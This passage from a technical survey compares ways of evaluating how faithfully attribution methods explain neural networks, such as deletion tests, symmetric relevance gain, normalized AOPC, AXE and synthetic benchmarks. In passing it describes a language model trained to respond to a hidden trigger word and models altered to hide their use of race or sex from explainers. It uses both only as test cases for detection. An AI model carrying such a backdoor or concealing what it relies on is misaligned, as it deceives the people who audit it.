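Tomsett and colleagues did not measure consistency between repeated runs, because they applied fixed attribution methods to a fixed network. Metrics that use random sampling need this check. Gevaert and colleagues calculated one such metric, sensitivity-n, 100 times for each of 256 images per dataset, using 100 random groups of $n$ pixels each time. A correlation calculated from 100 groups has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true value is near zero, so two runs on the same image can easily differ by 0.1 or more.

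They compared this with a version that removes random groups of segments instead of pixels. For each image, they divided the squared mean of the 100 scores by their variance to get a signal-to-noise ratio. The segment version had a much higher ratio on the three datasets with large photographs and a somewhat higher one on the others. An image has far fewer segments than pixels, so 100 random groups represent the possible combinations better.

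Sampling more groups also reduces differences between runs, though it can't make deletion and insertion agree. With 10,000 groups instead of 100, the standard error would fall to about 0.01.

Metrics that retrain networks vary with the starting weights, so Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on every altered dataset for ROAR. Retraining the model we want to explain can change the attributions themselves. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025) notes that the scores that explanations assign to words in language models are sensitive to randomness in training. If two trained models rely on different words, faithful attributions should differ, so a change in the ranking of methods would not show that the metric is unreliable.

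Duan and colleagues found that rankings stabilize within a single training run. They saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through a set of satellite photographs. The rankings after 100 and 150 passes were almost identical to the final one, and the ranking after 50 was only slightly less similar. Networks saved from one run are probably more alike than networks trained from different starting weights, so these results don't show how much a new seed would change the ranking.

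### Consistent scores that favor the wrong method

Even a perfectly reliable metric may not be valid. In the example with three photographs, alpha is 1 with either replacement because all the photographs have the same winner, but which one wins depends entirely on the replacement.

A shared removal operation can produce this kind of consistency. When a deletion test sets a linear model's features to zero, no method can score better than gradient times input on any image or in any run.

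Something similar may have happened in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. They standardized the images so that the mean color was zero, which is also the implicit baseline of gradient times input. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked first if they were replaced with the mean color, but DeepSHAP ranked first if they were replaced with random colors. Agreement between images was also higher with the mean color. This is what we would expect if gradient times input benefits from replacing pixels with its own baseline, but Tomsett and colleagues did not test for that, and they suggest that random colors may have lowered agreement by adding noise.

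Combining many tests doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Duan and colleagues merged their 26 rankings into one leaderboard, based on how often each method beat each of the others. Gradient times input came first, followed by integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. All three methods commonly use a zero baseline, and Duan and colleagues removed pixels by ablation in every case, which usually means setting them to zero. They expect a wider range of cases to make missingness bias more neutral, but adding networks and datasets would not average out an advantage that comes from the removal operation.

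Impact Coverage was one of the most consistent metrics that Gevaert and colleagues tested, but it has a different weakness. The tester pastes onto the image a patch designed to change the prediction, then checks how well the top-ranked pixels cover it. Such patches usually have strong contrast and fine detail, so, as Gevaert and colleagues point out, a method could score well just by marking high-contrast regions, without describing the network's behavior.

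Hedström and colleagues designed MetaQuantus, a software framework for finding unreliable metrics without knowing the correct attributions. It first changes the input or the network's weights slightly, so that the prediction stays the same, and checks whether the metric's scores barely change. It then makes disruptive changes and checks whether the scores change too. *FRIES* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2026) proposes another framework for estimating how inconsistent these metrics are.

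Hedström and colleagues state that tests like theirs assess a metric's reliability but can't establish its validity. A metric that ignores the network should fail when they randomize the network's weights, and one that reacts to tiny changes should fail when they add slight noise. But a deletion test that sets pixels to zero could pass both checks and still favor gradient times input, because neither check changes what replaces a removed pixel.

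## Attempts to make scores independent of the removal operation

A tester explaining a finished classifier may not want to retrain it or test a substitute model. The tester can instead change how the test removes features or how it turns the outputs into a score. Researchers have combined the two removal orders, looked for better replacements for the removed features, rescaled the scores, and averaged over several replacements.

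### Subtracting one removal order from the other

Blücher and colleagues start from the random ranking. Let $M$ be the average output when the most important features are removed first, $L$ the average when the least important are removed first, and $R$ the average over many random orders. A good attribution has a low $M$ and a high $L$, but what counts as low or high depends on what replaces the removed features. Filling in content from another photograph makes the network's confidence drop quickly, so $R$ is small and every ranking gets a low $M$.

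They therefore measure each order as an improvement on chance, $R - M$ for one and $L - R$ for the other. The sum of the two is the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\text{SRG} = (L - R) + (R - M) = L - M.$$

The symmetric relevance gain is the score from removing the least important features first, $L$, minus the score from removing the most important features first. It is the sum of each order's gain over a random-order baseline, $R$, which cancels in the sum. A random ranking scores zero on average, whatever values replace the removed features, because reversing a random order gives another random order. If both orders use the same replacement values, $L$ equals the insertion score, and the symmetric relevance gain is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

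Within one setup, $R$ is the same for every attribution method, so subtracting it can't change their order. Any gain in consistency has to come from adding the two removal orders. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $R - M$ can't exceed $R$, and $L - R$ can't exceed $1 - R$. If $R$ is 0.2, removing the most important features first can improve on chance by at most 0.2, while removing the least important first can improve on it by up to 0.8. Consistent with these limits, Blücher and colleagues found that the average gap between the methods' curves grew with $R$ when the most important segments were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with $R$ when the least important were (−0.92). The order with the higher limit therefore produces larger gaps between methods and has more influence on the sum.

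The symmetric relevance gain produced 7 distinct rankings over the 40 setups that had earlier produced 17 and 23. The remaining changes involved neighboring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across setups was 0.0110 for $R - M$, 0.0128 for $L - R$ and 0.0005 for their sum. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so a fill that lowered one gain raised the other by nearly the same amount.

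*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) later applied the measure to language models by blocking attention to the removed words, so that the model generates text without access to them.

Weighting deletion and insertion equally is still a choice. In the earlier three-feature example, the ranking 3, 1, 2 was best on deletion and 1, 3, 2 was best on insertion. Their symmetric relevance gains are 0.075 and 0, so the first ranking scores higher, but only because the gap between the two rankings is larger on deletion. How to treat redundant features remains an open question.

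### Where the disagreement survives

Picard and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50 with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements. The ranking of the methods still depended on the replacement, and they describe the combined measure as no more stable than deletion or insertion alone. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues saw more agreement because their replacements removed too little information.

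The two results are hard to compare. Six methods and a random ranking can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and 12 methods in about 479 million, so a larger test has many more close pairs that can swap places. Picard and colleagues present a chart of ranks but no variance to compare with the 0.0005. Their explanation also depends on how information is measured. They record how far all the class scores shrink, and a patch from another photograph keeps some of those scores high. But the same patch lowers the model's confidence in the original class faster than any other fill that Blücher and colleagues tried, so by that standard Blücher and colleagues' test included a harsh replacement. The combined measure seems to reduce disagreement considerably for some sets of methods and fills, but it is not guaranteed to do so for others.

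Even complete agreement between the fills in one test would not show that the measure treats matched and unmatched methods alike. The linear model with weights $(4, 2, 1)$ and input $(1, 3, 2)$ shows why. For a linear model, $L = f(x) + f(b) - M$, so

$$\text{SRG} = f(x) + f(b) - 2M.$$

The first two terms are the same for every ranking. The symmetric relevance gain therefore orders the attributions exactly as deletion does:

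| Removal operation in the metric | 2, 1, 3 (zero baseline) | 3, 1, 2 (other baseline) | 1, 2, 3 (gradient) | Average random ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Set to zero | **2** | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Set to (0, 2.5, −3) | −2 | **2** | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lower by 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | **1.5** | 0 |

Higher scores are better here. The random ranking now scores zero in every row, as intended, but each row has the same winner as before. Subtracting the random ranking's score removes effects common to all the methods, such as how quickly a fill lowers the network's confidence. It doesn't remove the advantage of sharing the metric's baseline, because only one method has that advantage.

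The matched-removal test on ResNet-50 is consistent with this, since matched Shapley values usually scored best under the symmetric relevance gain too. With inpainting in the metric, the worst mismatch did 0.070 worse than the match on the combined measure, and 0.011 worse when only the most important segments are removed first. The combined measure also spreads the methods further apart, so the larger gap doesn't show that the bias grew, but the bias clearly did not cancel. The 40 setups could not have revealed it because they ranked only methods that score individual pixels, not those that cover segments.

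### Choosing a fill by what the network still recognizes

The average for the random ranking, $R$, also describes the fill itself. Blücher and colleagues call it the R-OMS score, for "reference-out-of-model-scope". To compute it, a tester removes segments at random and averages the probability of the original class, without using any attribution. A high score means the network still recognizes the image from what is left, while a low score means the fill has disrupted its prediction.

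Missingness bias can make a network confident in an unrelated class, such as "maze", so the score is based on the original class. If it were based on the highest probability for any class, such an output would count as reliable.

The choice of fill changed the R-OMS score more than any other factor tested. The typical spread was 0.188 between fills, 0.074 between numbers of segments, 0.055 between networks and 0.037 between segment shapes. The score also helped to predict which setups would agree. When the most important segments were removed first, its correlation with agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.57 for the fill or the number of segments. When the least important segments were removed first, the score's correlation with agreement was only 0.45, probably because a high $R$ leaves little room to separate the methods in that order.

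Diffusion models gave the highest R-OMS scores on both ResNet-50s. On a vision transformer, they produced nearly the same scores as dropping the tokens, and similar internal features. Blücher and colleagues take this resemblance as an argument for diffusion fills, because dropping tokens adds no replacement content. They also found that four pixel-scoring methods ranked in the same order on two tests, one that removed the most important segments first and used diffusion fills, and one that measured the symmetric relevance gain with simple inpainting. They recommend the second test for general use because it takes much less compute.

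But a high R-OMS score can mean either that the network handles the gap well or that the fill has restored the evidence. A generative model that restored every missing region perfectly would get the highest possible R-OMS score, yet removing features would never change the output, so every attribution would get the same score. A milder version of this problem appeared in the experiments, where segments that followed the outlines of objects raised the score for simple fills. Blücher and colleagues connect this with the leakage that Rong and colleagues found, where the shape of the gap reveals the class.

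### The husky and the snow

For example, suppose a classifier recognizes a husky only by the snow around it. Whichever part of the image the test removes, a diffusion model fills the gap with snow, so the probability of "husky" hardly falls. Even a faithful attribution, which ranks the snow first, therefore gets a bad deletion score. The symmetric relevance gain doesn't help, because the output stays high whether the test removes the most or the least relevant features first.

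Picard and colleagues conclude that generative fills suit only classifiers that don't rely on the background, which a tester can't assume in advance. In their second example, one attribution selects scattered pixels and another selects a structured region. The diffusion model rebuilds a picture with the same content from either mask, so the two attributions get the same deletion score. A low score may therefore reflect the diffusion model as much as the classifier.

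One can reasonably defend the fill as a form of conditional replacement. If the rest of the photograph implies snow, hiding part of the snow removes no information that the other pixels don't already provide. On this view the test has worked, but it measures a property of the data. Anyone who wants to know what the classifier relied on needs the snow to receive credit. A better generative model won't settle this, because it would restore the snow more reliably.

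### An image that is empty to the network

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without producing images far from the training data. They argue that it should not depend on the image being explained, or it may restore what was there. It should depend on the network, because a patch that looks blank to people can be evidence for a class. Their solution is to search for an image that the network itself treats as empty:

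$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\left\| h\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right\|^2.$$

Here $h$ is the network up to its last hidden layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ builds an image by adding up waves. The wave strengths, $r$, are fixed at their average in the dataset, which gives the image a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. The search adjusts only the positions of the waves, $\varphi$. If it succeeds completely, every value in the last hidden layer is zero and the class scores equal the constants of the final layer. The tester then replaces removed pixels with the corresponding pixels of this image.

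The optimized image reduced the trade-off seen with fixed replacements. It lowered the class scores more efficiently and kept the altered images closer to the training data.

That result is weakened because the search comes close to optimizing both measures directly. Setting the last hidden layer to zeros makes the class scores about as uninformative as possible. As Picard and colleagues note, it also keeps the distance to the nearest training image from exceeding the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set. The better trade-off confirms that the search worked, but it is not independent evidence that attributions get more accurate scores.

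The method has other weaknesses:

- The search controls only the complete replacement image. Most steps of a deletion test use a mixture of that image and the original photograph, and the seams between them can still create edges.
- The search may not find the best image, because the problem has many local solutions. Picard and colleagues acknowledge this and expect better optimization to help.
- Each network gets its own image, and these differ greatly. Comparing two networks then means comparing scores from different removal operations.

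The optimized image also doesn't solve the problem of matched removal, because it is still a baseline that an attribution method can share with the metric. For a linear model, integrated gradients with that baseline would have the best possible deletion score. Picard and colleagues suggest that attribution methods with a removal step could benefit from their findings too, but a method that adopted the new image would again share the metric's removal operation.

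### Rescaling by the best and worst possible scores

Normalized AOPC, proposed by Edin and colleagues, addresses the problem that different models have different best possible scores. It places each score between the lowest and highest that any ranking could achieve on the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

Two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1, show what the rescaling corrects. The first has weights $(0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4)$ and the second has weights $(0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2)$. The weights are perfect attributions for both models, but their comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, only because the second depends mostly on one input. After rescaling, both score 1.

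Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of the words. Edin and colleagues do this for texts of up to 12 words and use beam search for longer ones. Keeping five partial rankings was enough on most datasets, but news articles from AG-News needed 1,000. Even with five, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a data-center graphics processor.

Rescaling changed comparisons between models much more than comparisons between attribution methods. The table gives the rank correlation between the original and rescaled scores:

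| Dataset and metric | Ranking of models | Ranking of attribution methods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yelp reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Yelp reviews, sufficiency | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| AG-News, comprehensiveness | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| AG-News, sufficiency | 0.67 | 0.83 |

For one model and one text, the formula subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so it can't change the order of the attribution methods. The methods' average scores can change order only because different texts have different limits.

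For the same reason, normalized AOPC can't correct a bias toward attribution methods that remove words the same way the metric does. Edin and colleagues use the mask token in the metric and in five of their eight attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, and they use the same token to compute the limits for normalization. However, in their comparison of two models on Yelp reviews, they name DecompX as the best method, and it follows contributions through the network's layers instead of masking words.

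### Keeping the same number of words

Another imbalance arises when the sizes of the attribution scores determine how much of the input the test removes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found it in two metrics for language models, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency but remove words at random. In Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. Otherwise, the test sets its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) to zero. In Soft-NC, the same word has an 80% chance of being removed.

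An attribution with higher scores overall therefore keeps more words in the sufficiency test. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 20. The random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than every method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which had a Soft-NS of 0.138 and kept 62 words.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average chance of staying equals a target $\pi$:

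$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, the scores $(0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4)$ keep 2.4 of four words on average, and $(0.64, 0.64, 0.16, 0.16)$ keep 1.6. A target of 0.4 means keeping 1.6 of the four words on average. The first list meets it with $\alpha = 2$, which squares the scores and turns them into the second list, so both lists get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

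With this control, random scores ranked last in average sufficiency for both language models tested. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods for one model and two for the other, so either those methods or the test must have serious limits.

The correction equalizes how many words the test removes, but the test still replaces each removed word with a list of zeros. Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text. One method in their comparison, Value Zeroing, also computes its scores by setting parts of the model's representation of a word to zero. It gained no obvious advantage from this similarity to the test, but the correction would not have removed such an advantage.

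### Comparing the sizes of the scores with the curve

Deletion and insertion don't use the sizes of attribution scores. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that depends on them. Its insertion test plots two curves, one showing the model's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the other showing the restored pixels' share of the total attribution. The penalty is the average gap between the curves, and the test subtracts it from the insertion score. The deletion test adds the penalty instead, because lower deletion scores are better.

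For a photograph of a warplane, a variant of integrated gradients had a slightly better output curve than guided backpropagation, 0.992 against 0.975. But it spread small scores across the background, so its penalty was 0.183, compared with 0.067 for guided backpropagation. This reversed the order, with final scores of 0.809 and 0.908. Adding the same constant to every pixel's score also lowers the final score, but doesn't change ordinary insertion and deletion scores.

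Walker and colleagues also claim that the penalty makes the ranking less dependent on the baseline. They ranked three attributions per model with the usual baseline, ranked them again with random values or the dataset mean, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Their metric gave a higher correlation than the corresponding RISE metric in all 24 comparisons. For deletion with random values on ImageNet and a ResNet-101, the correlation was 0.680, compared with 0.369 for RISE. However, no correlation was higher than 0.680, and for insertion on satellite images with the ResNet the correlations were below 0.17. The test was also easy, because the three attributions were chosen for looking very different.

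Some of the added stability may reflect little about the model, because the second curve depends only on the attribution and is therefore identical under every baseline. Adding a component that the baseline can't affect would make any metric look more stable.

The penalty can even strengthen the preference for matched removal. In the linear example with a zero baseline, restoring features in the order given by the attribution $(4, 6, 2)$ raises the output in steps of 6, 4 and 2. These steps are proportional to the scores, so the two curves coincide and the penalty is zero. The gradient, $(4, 2, 1)$, gives steps of 4, 6 and 2, so its penalty is above zero. If removal instead lowers each feature by 1, the gradient's steps are 4, 2 and 1, and its penalty is zero while the other attribution's is not. The penalty therefore rewards attributions that match the effects of removal in relative size,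 whereas ordinary deletion rewards only a match in order.

### Averaging over several replacements

If no single replacement is right, a tester can use several. Schinagl and colleagues average their main results over black, gray and blurred replacements, and report each one separately in a supplement. This makes it harder to favor a method by picking a replacement that suits it. Blücher and colleagues write that the symmetric relevance gain is better suited to averaging than scores from either removal order alone, because its scale varies less between setups.

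An average over replacements is still a removal operation, however. It gives the score that a tester would expect after drawing one fill at random from the list. For a linear model, averaging deletion scores over several baselines gives exactly the deletion score for the average baseline. The linear example had one test with a baseline of zero and another with $(0, 2.5, -3)$:

| Ranking | Zero baseline | Other baseline | Average |
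|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2, 1, 3 | **5** | 8 | 6.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 | **6** | 6.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5.5 | 7.25 | **6.375** |

Lower scores are better. The ranking 1, 2, 3 is not the best on either test, but it has the best average score because it is the best order for the average baseline, $(0, 1.25, -1.5)$. An attribution method that used this baseline would match the combined metric. On a deep network, Shapley values computed from the average output over the same list of fills would match it similarly.

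When scores are averaged over several fills, the choice of fills also sets the weights. A tester who includes black, dark gray and blur gives two thirds of the weight to dark patches, intentionally or not. Fills that produce large score differences between methods also influence the average more than fills that produce small ones. Averaging ranks instead of scores removes this second effect, but it treats a lead of 0.001 like a lead of 0.1, and the result still depends on which fills are included. An average makes sense if the tester can explain why these fills, in these proportions, represent the changes that matter.

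Reporting results separately for each replacement avoids this problem because it doesn't require weights. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for VMamba, a type of image classifier, is a useful example. The paper settles the method's configurations on calibration data and names the mean color in advance as the main replacement for removed pixels. It then evaluates 1,000 new images and repeats the test with a blur, leaving the attributions unchanged. Naming the main replacement in advance prevents a choice based on the results, and the second test shows whether the ranking of methods depends on that choice. If a method leads under both replacements, the specific replacement is a less likely explanation for its lead. However, both tests cover pixels and use the same network's output, so a method that benefits from this shared procedure could lead under either replacement.

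## What a faithfulness score can settle between attribution methods

Every repair so far, from hiding the mask to averaging over fills, still depends on some rule for what happens to a removed feature. This leads to a general objection, that faithfulness metrics are circular:

1. A metric that tests attributions by removing features needs a removal operation.
2. Each removal operation has its own best attribution.
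3. No removal operation is correct for every purpose.
4. So a score measures how well an attribution fits one removal operation, not how faithful it is in general.

### How far the premises hold

It is hard to measure faithfulness without choosing a way to remove features. Even dropping a vision transformer's tokens, which requires no replacement values, is a choice about how to represent missing features. Retraining lets a network adapt to replacement values, but someone still has to choose them.

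The best attribution can change with the removal operation, but it does not always, so a tester has to check. Take the linear model with weights $(4, 2, 1)$ and input $(1, 3, 2)$, and suppose that a deletion test replaces every removed feature with the same number $t$. Removing the three features lowers the output by $4(1-t)$, $2(3-t)$ and $2-t$ respectively. For any $t$ between −1 and 2/3, the second feature causes the largest fall and the third the smallest, so the ranking 2, 1, 3 gets the best score.

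No removal operation suits every purpose. A bank looking for an error in an applicant's record and a biologist looking for relevant genes may need different replacements. But some operations fail for reasons unrelated to which attribution method they favor. Setting blood sugar to zero describes a dying patient rather than a missing test, and a diffusion model that repaints the snow behind a husky leaves snow in the image. Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline almost always wrong for images. A tester can rule out such operations for a given purpose before seeing any scores.

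The conclusion therefore holds, but "circular" is too strong. Once the tester has fixed the fill, the score still depends on how the network responds, so the result can be a surprise. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that an attribution method's dependence on a baseline is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

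Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, formally support the idea that no attribution is best for every purpose. They treat an attribution as the coefficients of a simple model $g$, usually linear, that approximates the network $f$ on a set of altered inputs called the neighborhood. Eight methods fit this description, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They differ only in their neighborhoods and in how they measure error. For example, SmoothGrad creates its neighborhood by adding Gaussian noise to the input, while integrated gradients multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1.

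Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models and $\ell$ the error at a single input. The distance between the network and the class is

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x),$$

which is the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the best simple model. The theorem states that however well an explanation fits the network in one neighborhood, there is another neighborhood where its largest error is at least $d$. The proof is short. No simple model keeps its error below $d$ everywhere, so every explanation has an input where it is off by at least that much. Any neighborhood containing that input will do.

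For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, and measure the absolute error. The straight line with the smallest maximum error is $2x - 0.5$, which is off by at most 0.5, so $d = 0.5$. The gradient at $x = 2$ gives the line $4x - 4$, which is off by only 0.01 at $x = 1.9$ but by 4 at $x = 0$. The line $2x$ gives the exact effect of changing the input from 2 to 0, but it is off by 1 at $x = 1$.

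The theorem assumes only one thing about the error measure, that it is zero exactly when the two models agree throughout the neighborhood. But it allows any neighborhood, including one made of inputs of no practical interest, and it concerns the largest error instead of the average. It doesn't imply that all methods do equally well on average, or that two reasonable removal operations must favor different methods. It also has little bearing on methods that don't fit a simple model in this way. Han and colleagues put Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT in that group.

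If the network itself belongs to the simple class, $d$ is zero and one explanation can be best everywhere on metrics that test predicted changes. For example, the weights of a linear model predict every change in its output exactly, so their infidelity is zero under every perturbation. On metrics that test rankings, such as deletion, the best explanation can still depend on the baseline, as it did with zero and $(0, 2.5, -3)$ in the earlier linear example. Deletion uses only the order of the scores, and the order of the falls in output can change with the baseline.

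Han and colleagues use this special case to check attribution methods. If a model belongs to the simple class, a method should be able to recover it exactly for some setting of the method's noise. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers how much a user learns about a model from an explanation of one prediction, and finds that common explanations are informative only if the user can already assume that the model is simple or robust.

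### Three views on fair rankings

Blücher and colleagues argue that suitable metrics can rank attribution methods fairly. Their symmetric relevance gain produced similar rankings in most of their setups, and mismatched Shapley values still beat most other methods. When one method's lead is much larger than any effect of changing the fill, the fill probably did not create the lead.

Picard and colleagues argue that existing baselines don't allow a fair ranking of attribution methods, because the baselines that remove the most information also produce the strangest images. This is a good reason to distrust a complete ranking of a dozen methods under one baseline, but it doesn't show that every large gap between two methods would disappear under another.

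Rawal and colleagues argue that a metric should not share the assumptions of the methods it evaluates. They propose three principles:

- *Local contextualization:* a metric should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes.
- *Model relativism:* a metric should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
- *On-manifold evaluation:* a metric's score for an explanation should not change if the model changes only on unrealistic inputs. (The manifold is the region of input space where real data lie.)

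Under local contextualization, a benchmark can't treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct attribution for every input, which is a common shortcut. In the mortality model, for instance, age gets different scores for different people even though its coefficient is the same.

### AXE, a metric that uses only real data

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to satisfy all three principles. It measures how well the top-ranked features alone predict the model's output, using only real records:

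1. Take the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation of one record.
2. Ignore every other column of the dataset.
3. Find the $k$ records closest to the explained one on those $n$ features.
4. Use the model's outputs for these neighbors to predict its output for the explained record.
5. Repeat this for every record, using that record's own top features, and report the share of correct predictions.

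The explained record has to be left out of its own neighbors, because otherwise $k = 1$ would usually give every explanation a perfect score. The published algorithm doesn't specify this.

Rawal and colleagues give a two-feature example in which the model outputs 1 only if the first feature is positive. The data form four clusters, centered on $(2, 2)$, $(-2, 2)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, -2)$. For a record at $(2, 2)$, if an explanation ranks the first feature highest, the neighbors come from the two clusters on the right, where the output is always 1, so the prediction is correct. If it ranks the second feature highest, the neighbors come from the two upper clusters, where about half of the outputs are 0, and the AXE score is about 0.5.

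AXE also passed all ten fairwashing tests, which use models altered to hide their reliance on race or sex from LIME or SHAP. Explanations that named the protected feature scored between 0.955 and 1.000 on AXE, and those that named a harmless foil scored between 0.680 and 0.765.

The margin is large, but the test suits AXE very well. On real records, the altered models' outputs depend only on the protected feature, so neighbors with the same value of that feature nearly always get the same output. The experiment shows that a model's behavior on synthetic inputs doesn't distort AXE's scores, but not how well AXE works when a model combines several correlated features.

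AXE has a removal operation even though it does not run the model on altered inputs. Averaging the model's outputs over real records with similar values of the top features estimates its output under conditional replacement. AXE is therefore a kind of sufficiency test, and an attribution method can share its assumptions too. For example, no method could score higher on AXE than one that tried every group of $n$ features and returned a group whose neighbors gave the correct prediction.

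Conditional replacement also can't show which of two features a model uses if they always move together. Suppose a survey carried out in a single year records age and year of birth, and the model uses only age. The nearest neighbors by age are also the nearest by year of birth, so AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names either one. No metric that follows on-manifold evaluation can distinguish these explanations, because a model that uses age and one that uses year of birth can give identical outputs for every real record.

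This matters for the audits AXE is meant to help. If postcode nearly determined race in a lender's records, an explanation that attributed decisions to postcode would score almost as well as one that attributed them to race, whichever the model used. Marginal replacement could distinguish the two explanations by changing one feature and not the other, but it would have to run the model on applicants who are rare or don't exist. An auditor has to decide which weakness is worse in each case.

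### FunnyBirds

Another way to check attribution methods is to build the data or the network so that the correct answer is known. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They remove a part by rendering the scene again without it, which leaves no blank patch to fill.

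They also put incomplete birds in the training set. An incomplete bird may fit several species, and the network learns to give those species equal probability. Removing a beak therefore produces an image like those the network has seen in training, unlike putting a black square on an ordinary photograph. Adding up the attribution within each of the five parts gives five scores, and one of the tests correlates these with the fall in output when each part is removed alone.

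Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. They also tried more realistic scenes with textured parts and real backgrounds, and found that the results changed little because the networks learned to ignore the distractions.

They put "ground truth" in quotation marks because the reference scores come from removing one part at a time, which treats the parts as independent. They acknowledge that this is generally false of the real network. An occlusion method that used the same rendering would correlate perfectly with these scores by construction. Another of their tests uses known sets of parts that are enough to identify a species, and compares an explanation with the set it matches best. An explanation could score well by highlighting a sufficient set that the network doesn't use.

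The FunnyBirds approach has limited transfer to other settings because ordinary photographs can't be rendered again without a beak, and most classifiers haven't been trained on animals with missing parts. It also can't show whether an attribution is right about individual pixels within a part.

### XAI-Units

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each has one known behavior. In one network, some features cancel the effect of others. In another, a categorical feature determines how much weight a numerical feature receives. The table shows the mean squared error between each method's scores and the known correct scores, so lower is better.

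| Method | Canceling features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |

All the methods did well on a plain weighted sum, but no method was best on all three harder networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that gradient methods do poorly on canceling features because the cancellation pushes the gradients inside the network to zero.

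However, even when we know how a network works, we still have to choose how to divide the credit among its features. Most of the planted answers come from setting features to zero in an order fixed by the benchmark. Suppose a network multiplies a number by a weight, which is 3 if a category is 1 and 1 if the category is 0. If the number is 2 and the category is 1, the output is 6. The benchmark first sets the number to zero, which lowers the output by 6, and then sets the category to zero, which changes nothing. The planted answer is therefore 6 for the number and 0 for the category.

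Exact Shapley values with a zero baseline would be 4 and 2, because they average over both orders. They give credit to the category, and changing it alone from 1 to 0 does lower the output by 4, but the benchmark counts this credit as an error. At least part of the 0.073 for Shapley value sampling therefore reflects a different convention rather than a mistake about the network.

Results can depend heavily on how a behavior was planted in the model. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a rare trigger word. In a version trained more aggressively to respond, removing one word at a time scored 1.000 for placing credit on the trigger, while integrated gradients scored 0.040. In the milder version, no method scored above 0.078. They accept that performance on handmade networks may not carry over to real ones.

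### WOMBAT

The planted answer is more reliable in *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026), which sets the weights of 14 graph neural networks. These networks treat atoms as points and pass messages along the bonds between them. Each outputs 1 if a molecule contains a particular chemical pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and they made no errors on millions of molecules. The correct attribution ranks the pattern's atoms above all others.

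In these networks, an atom whose features are all zero can neither send nor receive messages. Setting an atom's features to zero therefore has the same effect on the calculation as deleting the atom, so this is a rare case where the removal operation is not in dispute. The benchmark also requires methods only to identify which atoms belong to the pattern, not to divide credit among them.

Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of each network that classify molecules identically but differ in their last step. They scored each attribution method by how often it ranked a pattern atom above an atom outside the pattern, where 0.5 is chance. The gradient method scored 0.972 on the first version and 0.500 on the second, where the output levels off and the gradient vanishes. Integrated gradients scored 0.971 on the first and 0.999 on the second. The quality of an attribution can therefore depend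 on how a network carries out its decision rule, even when the rule is known and unchanged.

They then built a network to make integrated gradients fail. They started with a pattern for which the method had ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule, then added layers of redundant messages to the network without changing its decisions. Integrated gradients now ranked the atoms perfectly for only 7.6% of molecules. The method scales all the features up gradually from zero, and at these intermediate values the extra layers respond to atoms outside the pattern. Its scores correctly add up the gradients along that path, but the path includes partly present atoms, which no molecule contains.

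Zero corresponds to absence here because the network was designed that way. Matuszek and colleagues also built a more conventional network by hand, in which a list of zeros represents oxygen. Setting an oxygen atom to zero therefore removes nothing, and both integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling failed to credit oxygen atoms that the network needed.

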